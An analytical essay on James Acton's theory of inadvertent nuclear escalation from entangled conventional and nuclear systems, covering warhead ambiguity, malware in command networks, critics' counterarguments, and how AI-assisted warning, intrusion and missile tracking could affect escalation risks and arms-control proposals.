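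If China sent conventionally armed DF-26s into the field to threaten American bases during a war over Taiwan, the United States might mistake them for nuclear-armed missiles. American leaders could then think China was threatening to use nuclear weapons or secretly preparing to, which is a case of misinterpreted warning. They might disperse their own nuclear forces, make nuclear threats, or attack the missiles and the command system behind them. Chinese leaders would probably not have thought to offer reassurance, since they had moved only conventional missiles. To them, the United States would have brought nuclear weapons into a conventional war for no reason.

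If the missiles carry nuclear warheads but Washington thinks they are conventional, American commanders would have good military reasons to destroy them before they could hit a base or a ship. Losing a few would not disarm China, but it could set off crisis instability in Beijing. Acton thinks that, in the worst case, China might use a few nuclear weapons despite its no-first-use pledge.

If leaders usually assume the worst, as Acton expects, the first of these errors should be more common. But officials who assumed that a group of DF-26s was nuclear would not necessarily spare it, and might even make it their most urgent target. McNamara, for example, wanted any American air strike on Cuba to include the MiG-21s, partly because they might have a nuclear role.

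### Malware in a nuclear command network

In 2018 Acton described malware in a nuclear command system as a "virtual form of warhead ambiguity". Working out everything that a complex piece of malware can do is difficult and slow, so a government that finds one may mistake spying for an attack. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) lists this among several new ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Malware could also spread by accident from a system supporting conventional operations to one supporting nuclear forces.

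Spying and sabotage are hard to tell apart because both require an intruder to break into a network, learn how it works and keep the access hidden. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible US-Chinese crisis, finds a risk of inadvertent escalation because most cyberattacks need groundwork that resembles espionage. An intruder who has only copied files so far may be able to add destructive code later, so even a correct analysis of the malware would leave the victim unsure what the intruder planned to do.

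A missile strike on the same network would be easier to interpret in some ways. The victim would know it had been attacked and could inspect the damage, though it might still misread the attacker's purpose. With malware, the victim may not know whether an attack is under way, how far the infection has spread or whether a launch order would get through. The timing can also mislead, since a spy agency might plant malware in peacetime and the victim might find it years later, in the middle of a crisis. The agency's government could say it was only spying, but it would have to admit to the operation, and the victim would have little reason to believe it. However, malware that has done no damage may leave the victim time to investigate, which a missile strike might not.

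Acton accepts that nuclear networks are probably among the most secure anywhere, but notes that technical experts broadly agree that perfect security is "impossible". He argues that fear of an intrusion could be enough to create pressure to escalate, even if the intrusion failed.

There is little evidence of how governments would react. The Cato Institute points out that past cyber operations have not been escalatory, but it describes them as mostly political warfare and spying. Those operations therefore reveal little about how a government would react to malware in a nuclear command network during a war. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* had no real case to draw on either, because the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s.

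### Kroenig and Massa's case against entanglement

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the idea that entanglement creates a significant risk of nuclear war. They argue that this idea depends on a false dilemma, "use it or lose it". A leader who fears for the country's nuclear forces can negotiate, surrender, keep fighting with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or hide missiles in tunnels. Nearly all of these are better than firing first at an enemy that can retaliate, which invites the attack the leader fears. A small nuclear strike would not help either, since the United States could respond by destroying the rest of a vulnerable arsenal.

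Kroenig and Massa also doubt that anyone would have time to make the mistake. If a radar detects a bomber 100 kilometers away, flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour, the defender has six minutes to identify it, reach the national leader, get a decision and launch. After that, the bomber will have dropped conventional bombs or none, and the defender can call off any retaliation. They add that dual-capable weapons may even be stabilizing, because they give an enemy more targets to destroy in a disarming strike, and the enemy may leave them alone for fear of escalation.

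The six-minute calculation does little to weaken Acton's argument, because he also thinks a nuclear response to a weapon in flight is unlikely. He is concerned about the days or weeks before launch. He also expects several of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa offer a frightened leader, such as dispersing missiles, alerting bombers and making veiled nuclear threats, to frighten the other side. Kroenig and Massa concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly raise the risk of an accident.

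They are more persuasive when they complain that entanglement theorists are vague about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They quote, for example, Acton's statement that a government's countermeasures "could feed an escalation spiral or even precipitate nuclear use". Acton explains in much more detail how such a spiral might begin than how it would end.

Kroenig and Massa also cite past conflicts that involved dual-capable weapons but did not turn nuclear. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American bombers of a type that could carry nuclear weapons, while American leaders were making nuclear threats. In 1991 the United States wrecked Iraq's command system, partly with dual-capable bombers and cruise missiles, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. India flew Mirage 2000 fighters, the mainstay of its air-delivered nuclear force, against Pakistani forces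 in 1999 and in later raids. Indian sources say that Pakistan used dual-capable aircraft in 2019.

Acton answered the same argument about American cruise missiles by saying that the United States was not at war with Russia when it fired them. That reply also works for Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. It works less well for Korea, because Soviet pilots took part and American bombers on reconnaissance flights entered Soviet airspace. It does not work for India and Pakistan, which both had nuclear weapons and were fighting each other.

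The South Asian cases make it hard to believe that dual-capable aircraft are likely to start a nuclear war merely by appearing in combat. But Acton's claim is about a much larger war, in which a government might fear for its nuclear forces or think its enemy was about to use nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory. They also say that dual-capable weapons have never plausibly been in a position to disarm an enemy.

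Acton's cases show that governments misidentify weapons and that one side's nuclear alert can prompt another's, but none of them led to nuclear use. He warns against concluding from this record that escalation is very unlikely, because there have been few crises that could have turned nuclear. For the same reason, the record cannot show that the risk is high either.

Kroenig and Massa nevertheless advise the United States to keep targeting its adversaries' dual-use systems, including nuclear command networks, "with little fear" of inadvertent escalation. Most of their cases are about aircraft on conventional missions. For attacks on command networks, they rely on the case of Iraq and admit they have no comparable case involving a nuclear-armed state. Their evidence gives good reason to keep flying dual-capable bombers, but it gives very little reason to assume that China or Russia would tolerate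 a campaign against its nuclear command system.

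## Artificial intelligence, human control and the measures Acton proposes

Acton has said very little in public about artificial intelligence, and he does not appear to have commented on the US-Chinese commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. His 2019 essay on the future of C3I entanglement looks one or two decades ahead and considers hypersonic interceptors, anti-satellite weapons and the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace, but it does not mention AI. Neither does the 2018 brief he wrote with Li and Zhao. Its closest remark is about uninhabited underwater vehicles, and it concerns their lack of a crew rather than machine judgment. Acton and his colleagues thought the United States might use these vehicles more aggressively than submarines because no crew would be at risk, and that an adversary might be unable to tell which of its submarines the vehicles were hunting.

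In July 2026 Acton and Panda wrote that new technology may threaten American nuclear forces and, "even more so", the systems that command them. They added that it might help the United States destroy an enemy's weapons. AI could do both, but they do not mention it there. Acton's forthcoming book may say more. For now, readers have to rely on other writers or on inference to understand how AI bears on his theory.

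### What a human in the loop would prevent

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) cites their agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch.

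The Biden administration had already made a broader promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. In a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, it promised a "human in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning and intelligence a president would act on, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, having a human in the loop has historically meant that people check what the command systems report, deal with technical faults and decide whether to launch.

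A rule like this guards against a machine starting a nuclear war by itself, but all three of Acton's mechanisms can lead to escalation while humans make the decisions. A Chinese leader might fear for the country's missiles, or an American president might mistake an attack on a satellite for the prelude to a nuclear strike. Escalation through the damage-limitation window doesn't even require a leader to misjudge the enemy.

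The Lima statement also does not cover most of the steps Acton expects to come before any use of nuclear weapons, such as dispersing missiles, issuing nuclear threats and bombing anti-satellite weapons. A government could let software shape each of these steps and still comply with the statement.

Other writers have independently reached similar conclusions. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to manage the risks of AI in nuclear command. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the decision to use nuclear weapons will always be a political and military one, and that AI could make people more likely to take it.

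Human control is still worth having because an officer may remember that China has a good reason to destroy a warning satellite in a conventional war, even if the software doesn't account for that possibility. But the officer needs time to raise the point and superiors who will listen.

### Errors and undue trust in warning

American early-warning systems are already partly automated. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that AI, if properly used, could reduce nuclear risk through better warning and more resilient retaliatory forces. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

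After an attack on a satellite, a warning center has to find out whether missiles are coming and work out why the enemy attacked the satellite. AI could plausibly help a lot with the first task. Software that combines data from radars and the remaining satellites might establish sooner that nothing is heading for the United States, which would make misinterpreted warning less likely.

The second task is harder because the same explosion fits both explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand attacks on warning satellites comes before a nuclear strike. A program that recognized 99 percent of those cases and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would raise about eleven alarms per thousand attacks, and only one would be genuine. A president who heard that the program was "99 percent accurate" could easily conclude from an alarm that a nuclear strike was almost certainly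 coming. Nobody could measure the real error rates, because there are no past nuclear attacks of this kind to test the program on. This argument is an inference from Acton's theory, but it is consistent with Lin (2025), who argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that some risks of using AI in the nuclear enterprise are inherent in machine learning.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable paper, suggests that the risks may change as people gain experience with AI. That seems right for maintenance or logistics. But nearly all experience with AI warning systems will come from peacetime, and a long record of being right in peacetime may lead people to trust a system in a way that would be dangerous in a war.

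Shorter response times could make this worse by leaving officials more dependent on the first explanation they receive. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, Acton's colleagues at Carnegie, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that AI could force dangerously short response times even if it never undermined nuclear deterrence, according to the episode summary by its host, Rodriguez.

### Intrusions by AI into dual-use networks

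Acton argues that a victim of malware may mistake spying for sabotage. His argument applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Hays (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* that digital command systems bring resilience but also new cyber weaknesses, so modernization may give intruders more to exploit.

The rest is inference. If AI makes intrusions cheaper, governments will probably attempt more of them, and victims will find more malware whose purpose they have to guess. An AI agent that can choose its next step inside a network is also harder to interpret than a fixed program. Investigators can take a fixed program apart and list what it does, but for an agent they would also need its instructions, which may be on a server in another country. An agent sent into a conventional logistics network might also accidentally enter a connected nuclear one,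 much as Acton fears ordinary malware could. The government that sent it might then sincerely deny having attacked a nuclear system.

Defenders would also have AI. Acton is worried partly because working out what complex malware can do is slow and difficult. Software that did this in minutes would remove some of the ambiguity, but it would help much less in determining the intruder's intentions.

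### Tracking mobile missiles

AI could also make mobile missiles easier to find. Panda, Acton's frequent co-author, thinks it may make nuclear weapons in general easier to find, according to *The wages of a nuclear war*, Engelsberg Ideas' review of his book *The New Nuclear Age*.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can now photograph a given place about six times a day, at a resolution of half a meter, and that the company plans up to 30 passes a day. If the passes were evenly spaced, the gap between them would shrink from four hours to 48 minutes. A truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour could travel 160 kilometers in the longer gap but only 32 in the shorter one. People could not search that many images quickly enough, which is why machine learning matters. Fetter and Sankaran think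 that autonomous vehicles with sensors and learning algorithms, guided by satellite data, could in principle identify, track and target launchers.

In 2013 Acton doubted that prompt-strike weapons could hunt mobile missiles, partly because the radar satellites they would need were expensive. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. His cost objection is therefore weaker than it was, though satellites must still find missiles despite cloud, camouflage and decoys.

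The same technologies can help the side that is hiding to deceive the enemy and communicate more reliably. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of articles on small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technology, including Fetter and Sankaran's. Glaser concludes that American prospects for a damage-limitation capability are "poor and declining". This agrees with Acton's view that the United States could not take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate.

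If Glaser is right, AI will not make a disarming strike work, but it could still make one look possible. Chinese leaders might disperse their missiles because they overestimated American tracking, and an American president who believed the tracking worked would have more reason to worry about losing the ability to track them. Both are inferences from Acton's first and third mechanisms, which depend on what leaders believe during a war.

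### What one government could do alone

Acton's proposals concern satellites, missiles and malware. He does not appear to have applied any of them to AI, so the applications to AI below are inferences.

Acton would begin by making civilian and military leaders aware of the problem. In his 2019 essay, he suggests making a senior official, such as the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, responsible for ensuring that war planning and purchasing decisions take escalation risks into account. He, Li and Zhao also want each government to study the risks and benefits of entanglement, probably in secret. An official with this job could examine AI warning tools before the military bought them and insist that they show commanders the conventional explanation for an attack as well as the nuclear one.

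It is difficult to get governments to take entanglement seriously. In 2018 Acton and colleagues saw little evidence that Washington had fully taken it into account in its war plans, or that the Trump administration would put much political effort into addressing it. Moscow and Beijing were even more complacent. Awareness also helps least with the damage-limitation window, because that problem does not come from a misunderstanding.

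More resilient C3I would help with all three mechanisms, since the loss of one satellite would matter less. Fetter and Sankaran expect that large constellations in low orbit could replace the few big warning and communication satellites in geostationary orbit. They compare Iridium's early communication satellites, which cost about $50 million each, with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which cost about $250,000 each. Warning satellites would cost more because they need infrared sensors, but the trend is toward cheaper satellites.

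A large constellation is also likely to be dual-use. The United States and China are building theirs mainly for conventional operations, and Fetter and Sankaran note that these could make adversaries worry about the survival of their nuclear forces. A network that reassured the United States might therefore alarm China. Resilience against AI errors would instead mean having a second source of warning that did not pass through the same software.

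Acton also thinks the United States and Russia could lower the risk by relying less on launch under attack or giving it up. Leaders who did not have to fire before the warheads landed could wait for better information, including when an AI system had raised the alarm. This is probably the proposal of his that applies most easily to AI. It would be harder for Russia, which relies on silos, than for the United States, but an American president would still have to accept the possible loss of the country's land-based missiles.

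Acton also suggests that NATO keep more conventional forces in the Baltic states, so that it would have less need to strike C3I deep inside Russia. He concedes that Moscow would "unquestionably" find this provocative. He is in effect proposing to accept more tension in peacetime for less danger in a war, and reasonable people could disagree with that.

### The 2018 threat of a nuclear response

The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review tried to protect American nuclear-related C3I by raising the possibility of nuclear use in response to nonnuclear attacks on it. Acton (2018) gave his opinion in the subtitle of *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, "Right Problem, Wrong Solution". A year later he called the threat "disproportionate" and said that adversaries might dismiss it as bluster. He thought that public statements in less bellicose language could help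 to warn them of the risks.

There is a case for the threat. Acton himself believes that an attack on American satellites could end in nuclear use, so Chinese planners ought to know that. If Washington instead said it would interpret such attacks charitably, the attacks might become more attractive.

But the threat describes the danger badly. In Acton's account, the United States might escalate because it misread the attack or feared losing its chance to limit damage, not because it thought a satellite was worth a nuclear war. A planner may be right that no president would trade cities for a satellite and still miss this risk. A warning that Washington might mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear war would be easier to believe. The threat looks even worse if "attack" includes cyber operations, because a victim that mistook espionage for sabotage might feel bound to carry out the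 threat.

### What would need an agreement

In 2019 Acton thought that even serious talks with Russia or China about the risks would be a major breakthrough, but he listed measures for governments to prepare in case political conditions improved.

One of Acton's proposals is an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would help protect the warning and communication satellites in high orbits. He had earlier raised, with Li and Zhao, a wider ban on testing and deploying weapons built specifically to attack satellites. Both agreements would be hard to draft. The wider ban would not restrain missile defenses that can also hit satellites, although Acton, Li and Zhao think that dedicated weapons may be a much greater threat to satellites in the highest orbits. The limit on high-altitude tests would not stop jamming or hacking. That limit has little to do with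 AI, except that it would protect the sensors on which any warning software depends.

A norm against cyber interference with C3I would apply directly to AI, because it would cover intrusions whether people or AI systems carried them out. Acton wants the norm to cover "any form" of interference, and he admits that it would be very challenging to define and implement. A ban that included espionage would require governments to give up intelligence they value, and they could cheat without much fear of discovery. If the norm allowed espionage, the victim would still have to guess what the malware was for. Because so much C3I is dual-use, the norm would also protect conventional command networks that all three militaries want to attack in a war. Governments would have to accept responsibility for intrusions by AI agents, even when they had not specifically ordered them.

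Acton would also count long-range boost-glide weapons under the main limits of a future US-Russian treaty. This would cap their numbers, make deployments more transparent, and reduce, though not remove, another risk that worries him. Warning satellites are probably the best existing means of detecting the launch of these weapons, so if the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia's satellites would become useful in a conventional war and the United States would have a reason to attack them.

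New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, so there is now no treaty to which the gliders could be added. As of July, Acton and Panda knew of no evidence that either country had exceeded the treaty's limits, but they did not expect this to last. China was never a party, so even a successor would leave out the Chinese gliders that worry American planners in the Pacific if it covered only the United States and Russia.

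The 2018 brief contains a more modest idea, a joint US-Chinese statement recognizing the risks of nonnuclear attacks on nuclear C3I. The Lima statement shows that the two governments can agree on a sentence about nuclear control, but they gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither was known to want a machine to make the decision. Both appear to want the option of attacking the other's satellites and command networks, so it would be much harder for them to sign a sincere statement about those attacks.
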